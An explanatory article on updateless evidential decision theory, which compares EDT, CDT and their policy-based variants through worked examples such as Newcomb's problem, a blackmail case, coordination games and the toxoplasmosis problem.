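# Updateless Evidential Decision Theory: Choosing Policies by Conditional Expected Utility

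## Choosing acts and choosing policies

Updateless evidential decision theory (UEDT) is a theory of rational choice. An agent that follows it considers plans that cover everything it might observe, works out which one looked best before it observed anything, and then carries out the part that fits its situation. The theory takes a position in two disputes. Philosophers have argued since the late 1960s about acts that are evidence of good outcomes without causing them, and more recently about agents who can foresee that new information will lead them to act against their earlier plans.

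### Conditional expected utility

Decision theorists usually describe an agent by its probabilities, which measure how strongly it believes various propositions, and by a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the agent wants it. Let A be an act open to the agent, and let S₁, …, Sₙ be possible states of the world, exactly one of which obtains. The conditional expected utility of A is

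EU(A) = P(S₁ | A) · U(A and S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | A) · U(A and Sₙ)

This is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given that the agent performs A. The conditional probability P(S | A) is P(S and A) divided by P(A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that this definition applies only when P(A) is not zero.

In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student has to decide whether to study for an exam. She puts her chance of passing at 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. Her utilities are 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for having fun and passing, and −2 for having fun and failing. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. Studying has the higher expected utility, even though having fun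 is better whether she passes or fails, because the probabilities of passing and failing are conditional on what she does.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it and on what the agent has observed. Richard Jeffrey gave the classic account in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. CDT replaces P(S | A), the probability of state S conditional on act A, with the probability that S would obtain if the agent did A. That probability differs between acts only where the acts help to bring about or prevent S.

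One way to make the causal version precise is to draw a graph of what causes what, cut every arrow leading into the act, set the act by hand, and see what changes downstream. The notation for this operation, called an intervention, is do(A). With E for expectation, U for utility, a for the act and o for what the agent has observed, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, express the two quantities in essentially this form:

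EDT: E[U | A = a, O = o]

CDT: E[U | do(A = a), O = o]

We can estimate the first quantity by watching similar agents in the same situation and recording what they saw, did and received. To estimate the second, we need something like a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns the acts. The two rules agree in the student's case because studying causes passing.

### Newcomb's problem

The rules give different answers in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Beforehand, a predictor forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if the forecast was one-boxing. Suppose the predictor is right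 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and let utility equal dollars.

For EDT, the agent's choice is strong evidence about the contents of the opaque box:

One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Two-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

An agent following EDT therefore takes one box. CDT holds the contents fixed, because the agent's choice cannot change them. Let q be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing $1,000,000q + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the predictor's accuracy does not affect the comparison.

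Philosophers still disagree about which answer is right. One-boxers point out that people who reason as they do nearly always leave with a million. Two-boxers reply that the predictor gave those people better options to begin with, much as business-class passengers are richer than other passengers even though flying business class doesn't make anyone rich. They also argue that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise taking both boxes, whatever she saw. The philosopher David Lewis accused EDT of an irrational policy of managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, find the charge questionable. They observe that to work out how much utility an act would yield, we want to consider only the worlds in which the agent performs it, and the conditional probability measures how likely each state is within those worlds.

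Some defenders of two-boxing hold that the best disposition and the best act can differ. They grant that a rational person who expected to face Newcomb's problem would develop a disposition to one-box, but they think two-boxing is still the rational act once the person faces it.

### Priors, updating and policies

A prior is the probability distribution an agent holds before it accounts for any observation. An observation is the information the agent has when it acts. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) counts memory as part of the observation, so one observation can include a long history. Updating means replacing the prior probability P(S) with P(S | o) after the agent observes o. If an urn holds five red and five white balls, the prior probability that the second ball drawn will be red is 1/2. If the first ball drawn is red, the updated probability is 4/9.

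A policy is a function that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. If an agent has three possible observations and two available acts after each, it has 2³ = 8 policies.

EDT and CDT both select acts after updating, and in ordinary situations the agent loses nothing by working this way. Suppose that the agent's policy has no bearing on how likely each observation is, and that what follows an observation depends only on the act the agent performs then. The expected utility of a policy π becomes a sum with one term for each observation:

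EU(π) = Σ P(o) · E[U | o, π(o)]

The agent can maximize the sum by maximizing each term separately, which is the same as updating on o and picking the best act. Betting on the urn has this structure, so an agent that chose its whole betting policy in advance would bet just like one that updated after every draw.

The equivalence can fail when someone predicts the agent's response and acts on the prediction. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who has the agent's source code and is very good at predicting its behavior builds a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once deployed, the virus will crash the market unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher is risk-averse and deploys the virus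 only once confident that the agent will pay.

Now suppose the agent learns that the virus is in place. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so EDT and CDT both lead it to pay. Before the agent learned this, refusing came out better. Soares and Fallenstein make the researcher a perfect predictor, but the result also holds if the researcher sometimes errs. Suppose the forecast is right 99% of the time and the researcher deploys the virus exactly when the forecast is payment. An agent whose policy is to pay then faces the virus with probability 0.99 and loses an average of $99 million. An agent whose policy is to refuse faces the virus only when the forecast is wrong, and loses an average of $1.5 million (0.01 × $150 million).

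| | Pay on seeing the virus | Refuse on seeing the virus |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, judged after seeing the virus | $100 million | $150 million |
| Expected loss, judged by the prior | $99 million | $1.5 million |

Decision theorists call this pattern dynamic inconsistency. If the agent could commit early, it would strictly prefer a different choice from the one it makes when the time comes, even though its preferences over outcomes stay the same and it updates correctly. It would pay for a device that bound it to refuse. The same weakness undermines threats. Demski and colleagues give the example of mutually assured destruction, where an agent following EDT or CDT cannot credibly promise to retaliate, because retaliating has only downsides once the attack has happened.

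Once the virus is running, refusing costs $50 million more than paying and undoes nothing. A defender of updating can say that the agent should have bound itself earlier and, having failed to, should now pay. MacDermott and colleagues use a problem related to Newcomb's to argue the opposite. An agent that acts as it would ideally have committed itself to act gets the same results without needing a chance to commit. They add that, to act this way, the agent has to select a policy and also stop conditioning on its observation. Both changes matter in the blackmail case, because an agent that compares whole policies but still takes the virus as given will pay, since the policy of paying costs $100 million and the policy of refusing costs $150 million.

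### The updateless evidential rule

Under UEDT, an agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, conditional on the agent having that policy. In the blackmail case, that policy is to refuse, with an expected loss of $1.5 million, and the agent refuses even when faced with the virus.

Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea of choosing by policy to the philosopher David Gauthier's work of 1994, and mention a similar procedure that another philosopher, Christopher Meacham, proposed in 2010. UEDT descends directly from Wei Dai's 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai imagined the agent as a program that knows its own source code, receives an input and must return an output. For each possible output, the program forms a probability distribution over how the world would run if it returned that output. It then returns the output with the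 highest expected utility. It never explicitly revises its probabilities based on the input. Dai's first example was counterfactual mugging, a puzzle about whether to pay up after losing a coin toss. The proposal later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

Dai's post left open how the program should arrive at those distributions, and later forum writers discussed a version that uses ordinary conditional probability. Scott Garrabrant's post *Conditioning on Conditionals* describes an "updateless EDT" agent that does not update on its observation but still conditions on how it responds to that observation. In a 2021 conversation published as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described updatelessness as evaluating policies relative to some prior, and distinguished a version that reasons with conditionals from one that reasons with causal interventions.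 MacDermott and colleagues formally defined the two versions and abbreviated them as UEDT and UCDT (updateless CDT). *Understanding updatelessness in the context of EDT and CDT* instead reserves "UCDT" for a theory built on logical counterfactuals, which concern what would follow if the agent's algorithm had a different output.

A UEDT agent evaluates policies using its prior, whereas EDT and CDT agents evaluate acts using their updated beliefs. It conditions on each policy, whereas a causal theorist would intervene. These two choices define UEDT, and either can be made without the other, so there are four theories. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) makes the general point that every theory that updates has an updateless counterpart.

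A prisoner's dilemma between identical agents isolates the difference between conditioning and intervening. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Conditional on its own choice, an agent can be sure that its twin chooses the same, so cooperation has expected utility 2 and defection 1. Intervening on the agent's choice does not change the twin's, so if the twin cooperates with probability p, cooperation has expected utility 2p and defection 2p + 1. Conditioning therefore favors cooperation, while intervening favors defection. Neither agent observes anything relevant before choosing, so evaluating policies instead of acts changes neither result.

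| | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin | Blackmail, once the virus is in place |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | cooperate | pay |
| CDT | defect | pay |
| Updateless EDT | cooperate | refuse |
| Updateless CDT | defect | refuse |

Newcomb's problem is less useful for telling the two updateless theories apart, because an agent following either one takes one box. In the causal graph that MacDermott and colleagues draw, the agent's policy affects the forecast, so intervening on the policy changes the contents of the opaque box. Updateless CDT depends on that causal link, whereas UEDT needs only a correlation between policy and forecast. Soares and Fallenstein also consider a researcher who makes the forecast from a copy of the agent's original code, taken before the agent had any opportunity to bind itself. The agent's later choice of policy has no causal influence on that forecast, so the agent pays under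 updateless CDT but refuses under UEDT.

In the 2021 exchange, Garrabrant added a third choice: whether the agent thinks of itself as one physical object or as an algorithm that may be running in several places. MacDermott and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to an evidentialist, because evidence about what one agent decides is already evidence about what similar agents decide in similar situations.

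The reasons for the two choices may be harder to separate than their definitions. In the post *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Abram Demski describes treating updatelessness and the evaluation of hypothetical acts as separate problems, then coming to doubt that they were. One of Demski's arguments for EDT-style reasoning was that an agent whose causal estimates differ from its conditional ones will accept a series of bets that is sure to lose money. This is an objection to dynamic inconsistency, and EDT is also dynamically inconsistent, so Demski concluded that the argument supports UDT more directly. Demski has since withdrawn support for the direction the post proposes but stands by most of its specific observations.

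## The rule: one response at a time or the whole policy

Dai's 2009 program chose an output only for the input it had received, while a UEDT agent chooses its responses to all possible observations together. The two procedures lead to the same act in many problems, but an agent that chooses one response at a time can fail to coordinate with itself.

### The two formulas

Demski and colleagues refer to the procedures as UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1. With their symbol for the agent's own policy written out in words, the formulas are:

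UDT 1.0: after observing o, perform the act a in A(o) that maximizes E(u | my policy maps o to a)

UDT 1.1: adopt the policy π in Π that maximizes E(u | my policy is π)

Here A(o) is the set of acts available after observation o, and Π is the set of all policies. The agent's utility u depends on how the world turns out, and E is its average under the prior. A UDT 1.1 agent finds the best policy and then performs the act that policy assigns to its actual observation. The second formula defines UEDT if we read the vertical bar as ordinary conditional probability.

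EDT also conditions on the observation, and the LessWrong wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* describes UDT 1.0 as EDT without that condition. In UDT 1.0, the observation still determines which response the agent is choosing, but the agent doesn't treat it as evidence. In the market-crashing virus case, a UDT 1.0 agent already refuses to pay. Only one observation there calls for a choice, so choosing the response to it is the same as choosing the whole policy.

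Demski and colleagues separate the name of the agent's policy from its contents to make sense of the condition "my policy maps o to a". Without this distinction, the condition can look ill-formed. The policy is a definite function, so the condition seems to be either a tautology, which adds no information, or a contradiction, which leaves the conditional expectation without a value. Inside the expectation, "my policy" is a term in the agent's own language, and the condition means something like "I do a". The candidate is fully spelled out, either as a particular act or as a table that lists an act for every observation. An agent that hasn't yet worked out which table is its own can give each candidate a probability between 0 and 1, much as someone who hasn't added up a column of figures can give some probability to the total being even.

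The definitions also seem circular, since the agent's policy is calculated using a formula that refers to that policy. Demski and colleagues point out that quines resolve this. A quine is a program that can reproduce its own source code, so it can refer to itself without containing an endless series of copies.

### The red and green buttons

Demski and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two versions with a small experiment. An experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these payoffs throughout.

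There are two observations ("first time" and "second time") and two acts, so there are four policies. Suppose the agent's prior gives each press an independent 20% chance of being green.

| First press | Second press | Prior probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | green | 0.04 | $10 |
| green | red | 0.16 | $0 |
| red | green | 0.16 | $0 |
| red | red | 0.64 | $5 |

For a UDT 1.0 agent at the second press, the probability that it also presses green the first time, given that its policy is to press green now, is 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2. Given that its policy is to press red now, the probability that it also presses red the first time is 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.8.

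Green: 0.2 × $10 = $2

Red: 0.8 × $5 = $4

The agent presses red. The numbers are the same for the first press, so it presses red then too and leaves with $5. Its prior belief that it would probably press red was correct, and the outcome would give it no evidence that the belief cost it $5.

A UDT 1.1 agent compares whole rows of the table. Conditional on each policy, the payoff is certain, so the four expected utilities are $10, $0, $0 and $5. The agent therefore presses green twice. The prior gave this policy a probability of only 0.04, but any other positive probability would have led to the same choice.

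UDT 1.0 gets the case right under many other priors. If the presses are independent and each is green with probability g, pressing green is worth $10g and pressing red is worth $5(1 − g), so the agent presses green whenever g is above 1/3. If each press still has a 20% chance of being green, but pressing green on one occasion is evidence of pressing green on the other, the agent presses green once the conditional probability of a matching green press rises above 3/7, or about 43%. An agent that is sure its two presses will match compares $10 with $5 and presses green. But the agent's choice depends on its advance guesses about its own behavior, which are not part of the problem the experimenter set.

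The case also works only if the two observations differ. If the experimenter didn't tell the agent which press it was facing, one entry in the policy would cover both presses, and a UDT 1.0 agent would choose green every time.

UDT 1.0 can go wrong even if the agent's memory isn't erased. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone flips a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice between $10 and $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen differently after the other result. Suppose the agent puts a 20% chance on choosing $20 after the other result, whatever it chooses now. Under UDT 1.0, asking for $20 is then worth 0.2 × $20 = $4 and asking for $10 is worth 0.8 × $10 = $8, so the agent asks for $10. It makes only one real choice, but it fails to coordinate that choice with the one it would have made had the coin landed the other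 way. A UDT 1.1 agent always asks for $20.

### How Dai found the flaw

Dai's first proposal gave some reason to expect that this wouldn't happen. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the consequences of a program's output include what happens wherever a logically equivalent program runs, since that program must return the same output for the same input. Dai described the solutions to sample problems as if the program optimized its whole mapping from inputs to outputs, and assumed that optimizing each output with these connections taken into account would optimize the whole mapping.

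In February 2010 Dai posted an apparent counterexample. Omega, the predictor in many of these puzzles, tells you that it has copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating with the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise they get nothing.

Suppose you are copy 1, considering A. If choosing A implied that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B would imply that copy 2 chooses B, and you would get nothing either way. If instead choosing A implied that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry both options would bring $10. In both cases you would be indifferent, so you might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and might as well choose A too, so both get nothing. Logical equivalence doesn't help, because the copies run the same program on different inputs.

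Dai's fix was to have the program evaluate every mapping it could implement before using its input. There are four, and the two that give the copies different options are each worth $10. The program picks one of these two, say A for copy 1 and B for copy 2. Both copies run the same calculation, so they pick the same mapping, and each then chooses the option the mapping gives it.

One reply to Dai was that a UDT 1.0 agent can succeed in this case if it starts with suitable probabilities. If it already believes that copy 1 will probably choose A and copy 2 will probably choose B, each copy does best by making the choice expected of it. A critic called this cheating, because whoever supplied those probabilities had already solved the problem for the program. The reply is right that UDT 1.0 fails only under some priors, as the button case confirms, but the critic also has a point, since a UDT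 1.1 agent can coordinate without starting from favorable beliefs about its own choices.

*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) sets out the two versions side by side. Each has a component M, which Dai called a mathematical intuition, that supplies probabilities for how the world's programs will run. In the first, M takes an input, an output and a possible course of events, and returns the probability of those events if the program were to return that output on that input. In the second, M takes an entire mapping from inputs to outputs in place of the single input and output. The program can therefore calculate the best mapping without using its input, and if it remembers the result, it never has to compute an expected utility again.

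Dai thought the repair was straightforward only when all the agents share the same source code and preferences. The example made Dai more pessimistic about agents that differ in either respect. If considering logical correlations can't guarantee a good outcome even among copies of one agent, it seemed unlikely to be enough for agents who want different things.

### The cost of choosing everything together

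If the agent has k acts available after each of n observations, there are kⁿ policies. The button example has 2² = 4. With two acts and 30 observations, there are 1,073,741,824 policies. A UDT 1.0 agent would need only 60 expected utilities to settle all 30 responses, and it could compute two of them whenever an observation arrived. Because an observation includes everything the agent remembers, n grows quickly. An agent that has received ten yes-or-no signals could have any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 histories. With two acts available after each history, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with 309 digits.

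An agent can sometimes find the best policy without listing them all. In a problem like betting on the urn, it can optimize each response separately, but no such shortcut is known for problems in general. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which a single player forgets some of what she knew, as in the button case. It proves that deciding whether any strategy reaches a given expected utility is NP-hard, so no known algorithm handles all such games in a reasonable time as they grow. The result holds even for games at most four moves deep with two acts available at each choice. If the player never forgets anything, an efficient algorithm exists.

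Tewolde and colleagues also describe strategies that the player can't improve by changing her response in one situation while keeping her responses in all the others. Every optimal strategy has this property, but so do some inferior ones, such as pressing red twice, where switching a single press to green turns $5 into nothing. In one of their games, the player chooses among three acts in one situation, with probabilities L, C and R, and between two acts in another, with probabilities X and Y. Her expected utility is 5LRX + RY. If she sets R and Y to 1, she gets 1, and she can't get more by changing her response in only one situation. If she changes both, setting L and R to 1/2 and X to 1, she gets 1.25.

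Demski and colleagues keep working with UDT 1.0 despite its flaw, partly because UDT 1.1 requires such a large search. They think nobody could feasibly build a powerful agent that selects all its responses in one computation, because a realistic agent has to do new reasoning when it meets a new situation. So their main theorems, on when an agent does not want to modify itself, concern UDT 1.0 and use assumptions that exclude the worst coordination failures. UDT 1.1 is still the clearer standard for what the agent is trying to achieve, even if the agent cannot do the calculation.

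### When the probabilities come with the problem

Both formulas need probabilities for what will happen given a response or a policy. Some models include these probabilities. In a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, an agent moves between states and collects rewards, and the chances of each transition and reward depend on the current state and act. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) generalizes this to Newcomblike decision processes, in which the chances can also depend directly on the agent's policy. The paper gives the example of self-driving cars. If other drivers know that a type of car always drives cautiously, they may cut it off more often, so the journey depends on the car's general policy as well as on what it does that day.

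Their version of Newcomb's problem has a predictor that knows the probability q with which the agent one-boxes. The opaque box holds 10 with probability q and is otherwise empty, and the transparent box holds 5. One-boxing has an expected reward of 10q and two-boxing has 10q + 5, so two-boxing is better by 5 under any fixed policy. The expected reward of the policy as a whole is

q × 10q + (1 − q) × (10q + 5) = 5 + 5q

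This is highest when q = 1, so the best policy is always to one-box. The agent can find this policy without a theory of how the predictor works, because the model specifies the rewards for every value of q, including values the agent would never choose.

Bell and colleagues then study a common kind of learning agent, which estimates the value of each act from experience and comes to favor the acts with the highest estimates. They prove that if such an agent's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that uses only acts that are best for an agent already following that policy. In their Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to two-box, which earns 5 instead of 10. In their coordination game, the opponent draws its act from the same policy as the agent, and matching on one act earns 2 while matching on the other earns 1. Always choosing the act that earns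 1 is ratifiable, much as pressing red is the better response for an agent that expects to press red.

Another of their examples, Death in Damascus, shows why an agent sometimes needs a randomized policy. Death will visit one of two cities, and he predicts the probabilities with which you will go to each. If you go to Damascus with probability d, so does he. Surviving is worth 10, so your expected reward is 20d(1 − d), which is 0 if you choose either city outright and 5 if you toss a fair coin. The count of kⁿ covers only policies without chance, and an agent that can randomize has infinitely many policies to compare.

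Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, get the probabilities from a "dependence function". It takes the agent's policy and returns the policies of everything that depends on that policy, such as a predictor or a twin. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 if the agent one-boxes and 0.25 if it two-boxes. With the usual prizes, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. Cooper and colleagues identify these values as the evidential version of a policy's expected utility, because they are calculated by conditioning on the policy. The dependence can be purely evidential, as when a twin merely reasons in a similar way.

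Policies can also be compared without a single prior. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that allows for several hypotheses without assigning probabilities to all of them and maximizes its worst-case expected reward. The agent found the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. UEDT, by contrast, requires a single prior that gives each policy a definite expected utility.

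The usual test cases for UEDT (counterfactual mugging, transparent Newcomb and XOR blackmail) all assume that the agent has such a prior. The description of each case gives the probability of every outcome under each policy, and the agent believes the description, so it only has to compute and compare expected utilities. Without such a description, an agent would also have to find the probabilities itself.

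## Conditioning on a future policy while still learning from the past

An agent can evaluate whole policies and still update on everything it has seen. An agent that reasoned this way paid up in the case of the market-crashing virus. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) developed such a theory in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, which extends EDT and CDT to agents that act many times instead of once. They found two natural extensions of EDT and one of CDT. One of the EDT extensions is easy to mistake for UEDT because it also conditions on a policy.

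### Two ways to extend EDT

In their model, the agent has a lifetime of a fixed number of steps. At each step, it performs an act a and then receives a percept e with utility u(e). The history h contains all its acts and percepts so far, so it corresponds to the observation in earlier formulas. The agent's beliefs form a single probability distribution μ over the percepts, the agent's own acts (each of which must have positive probability) and a hidden state s, such as the contents of a closed box. Since the hidden state can influence the acts, the acts are evidence about it.

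The action-evidential value of a policy π conditions each percept on the history and the act that comes just before the percept:

V(h, a) = Σₑ μ(e | h, a) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

The policy-evidential value also conditions on what the agent will do afterwards:

V(h, a) = Σₑ μ(e | h, a, the agent follows π from the next step on) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

In both formulas, V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with the act that π assigns to the longer history, and it is zero once the lifetime is over. "The agent follows π" means that every act in the history that actually unfolds matches π. Everitt and colleagues describe the two kinds of evidence as "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am". When only one decision is left, the two values are equal.

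One motivation for the policy-evidential form is that an agent which conditions only on its next act may ignore some of the information its deliberation provides. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) make a similar point about joint AIXI, an idealized learning agent that predicts its own acts along with its percepts. They call its rule, a kind of action-evidential theory, "somewhat short-sighted" because the agent doesn't condition on the decisions it intends to make later. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) still chose the action-evidential form for their theory of learning agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. It allows cooperation between similar agents and suits current AI prediction models, which estimate conditional probabilities. They didn't use the policy-evidential form because they considered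 it hard to formalize in their setting.

### Why CDT has only one extension

A policy-based version of CDT would intervene on all the agent's future acts at once. Everitt and colleagues prove, as their Proposition 7, that this gives the same prediction for the next percept as intervening on the next act alone. After the intervention, the probability of a whole sequence of percepts is

Σₛ μ(s | h) · μ(e₁ | s, h, a₁) · μ(e₂ | s, h, a₁, e₁, a₂) · …

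where the numbering starts from the present step. To find the probability of e₁ alone, we add up the sequences that begin with e₁. The later factors then sum to 1, and what remains is Σₛ μ(s | h) · μ(e₁ | s, h, a₁), which doesn't mention any later act. If we condition instead of intervening, the product also contains the probability of each act given the hidden state. Those factors don't disappear, so planned acts can change the agent's beliefs about s.

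MacDermott and colleagues' updateless CDT differs from ordinary CDT, but in their graph the policy itself affects the forecast. The graph here contains only the hidden state, the acts and the percepts, and fixing a future act doesn't affect an earlier forecast.

The causal theory also depends on how the modeler divides uncertainty between the hidden state and chance. If we merge all the hidden states into one and keep the probabilities of acts and percepts the same, neither evidential value changes, but the causal value becomes equal to the action-evidential value. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for making this division.

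### The toxoplasmosis problem

In the toxoplasmosis problem, a parasite makes people ill and also attracts them to cats. Altair (2023) introduced the problem in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, first published as a technical report in 2013. Altair wanted to replace the smoking lesion, an older puzzle in which readers have to imagine that smoking doesn't cause cancer.

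Someone hands the agent a kitten, which can't transmit the parasite. In the version Everitt and colleagues calculate, the agent has a 50% chance of being infected. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy agents with probability 0.2. Petting adds 1 to the agent's utility and illness subtracts 10. By Bayes' rule, an agent that pets the kitten has an 80% chance of being infected, and one that doesn't has a 20% chance.

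| | Pet the kitten | Don't pet it |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2 |
| CDT | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5 |

EDT therefore recommends leaving the kitten alone, and CDT recommends petting it. Altair shows that, in general, an agent following EDT pets the kitten only if the ratio of the pleasure to the harm of illness exceeds the difference between the two probabilities of illness. Here the ratio is 0.1 and the difference is 0.6. UEDT gives the same answer as EDT if the prior links the agent's policy to the parasite in the same way, because the agent observes nothing that would make the two theories' recommendations differ.

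Whether a deliberating agent should accept those probabilities is debatable. Arbital's *Toxoplasmosis dilemma* points out that if every EDT agent refuses, refusing doesn't distinguish healthy EDT agents from infected ones. An EDT agent that refuses should then expect the ordinary rate of infection. With the numbers above, refusing would be worth −5 instead of −2, which is still better than −7 if petting remains bad news. Another reply, the tickle defense, holds that the agent gets the bad news when it notices an urge to pet the kitten, so acting on the urge adds no further bad news. Arbital also observes that EDT agents who knew they would face the dilemma would prefer to commit to petting in advance, since petting because of a prior commitment would no longer be evidence of infection.

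### A doctor before the kitten

In the sequential version, the agent first chooses whether to see a doctor. Seeing the doctor lowers its utility by 4 and removes any risk of illness. An agent that doesn't see the doctor always meets a kitten if it is healthy; if it is infected, it meets one with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill. The probabilities of petting are the same as before, and the model assigns probability 0.5 to seeing the doctor whether or not the agent is infected.

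We can work backward from the kitten. If the agent meets one and doesn't pet it, the probability of infection is 1/21, for an expected utility of −10/21, or about −0.5. If it pets the kitten, the probability is 4/9 and the expected utility is about −3.4. Both evidential theories therefore plan not to pet. They disagree about what this plan implies for the first choice. For staying away from the doctor, Everitt and colleagues calculate:

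Action-evidential: 2/5 × (−10) + 3/5 × (−10/21) = −30/7 ≈ −4.3

Policy-evidential: 10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21) = −110/31 ≈ −3.5

Seeing the doctor is worth −4, so the action-evidential agent goes and the policy-evidential agent doesn't. Before any kitten has appeared, the policy-evidential agent treats its intention not to pet one as evidence that it is healthy, which lowers its probability of infection from 50% to 11/31, or about 35%.

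The size of this effect depends on how the model treats infected agents that meet no kitten. The agent always performs two acts, so these agents still have to choose "yes" or "no", although the answer has no effect. The calculation gives each answer a 50% chance. The policy is to answer "no", so conditioning on it discards half of the histories in which the agent falls ill without meeting a kitten. If we remove this choice, staying away is worth −210/41, or about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent sees the doctor too. Infected agents seldom meet kittens, so they pet one with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, compared with 0.2 for healthy agents, and so not petting a kitten, including when none appears, is slight evidence of infection.

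The informal argument concerns what the agent would do with a kitten, even if it never meets one. Suppose every agent has a disposition either to pet, with the same 80% chance of infection as before, or not to pet, with the same 20% chance. Conditional on the disposition not to pet, skipping the doctor is worth −2. The agent would then skip the doctor, as in the original story, but the calculation conditions on a disposition rather than on the acts that actually occur.

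### Making bad news unlikely

Conditioning on future acts seems to let the agent cheat. Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain, and the agent gives itself a 1% chance of standing on its head if it rains. It considers a policy of standing on its head if it rains and behaving normally otherwise. Few rainy histories match this policy but nearly all dry ones do, so the probability of rain conditional on the policy is about 1%.

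Everitt and colleagues block this by requiring time consistency. After every possible history, even an improbable one, the policy must choose an act with the highest value given that history. If it does rain, standing on one's head is usually not the best act, so the policy fails the test. They say this excludes most such policies.

The requirement doesn't help when the agent's response makes no difference. In the sequential toxoplasmosis problem, "yes" and "no" are equally good once the agent has fallen ill without meeting a kitten, so a time-consistent policy can include either answer. If the model gave "no" a 1% chance at that point, conditioning on a policy of answering "no" would reduce the probability of falling ill this way from 40% to less than 1%. The agent could then skip the doctor just because its policy includes an answer that makes no difference.

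### Looking into the box

Everitt and colleagues also extend Newcomb's problem in two ways. In one, the agent can first pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for two-boxing. The causal agent buys the contract if the predictor hasn't yet made its prediction, because the contract will lead the agent to one-box and the predictor will foresee this. Buying the contract and one-boxing is worth $700,000, compared with $501,000 for declining it and two-boxing. The evidential agents already expect to one-box, so they don't buy the contract.

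In the other, Newcomb with looking, the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing. The results for all five problems are:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one-box | one-box | two-box |
| Newcomb with a contract | don't sign, one-box | don't sign, one-box | sign, one-box |
| Newcomb with looking | don't look, one-box | don't look, one-box | indifferent to looking, two-box |
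| Toxoplasmosis | don't pet | don't pet | pet |
| Sequential toxoplasmosis | see the doctor, don't pet | skip the doctor, don't pet | see the doctor, pet |

The evidential agents avoid free information in Newcomb with looking because they know how they would respond to it. Once the agent sees a full box, two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. If the box is empty, two-boxing is worth $1,000 and one-boxing nothing. Both theories therefore two-box after looking, whatever they see. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the six possible policies have these values at the start:

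| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then one-box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then two-box | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Look, one-box only if the box is empty | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Look, one-box only if the box is full | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |

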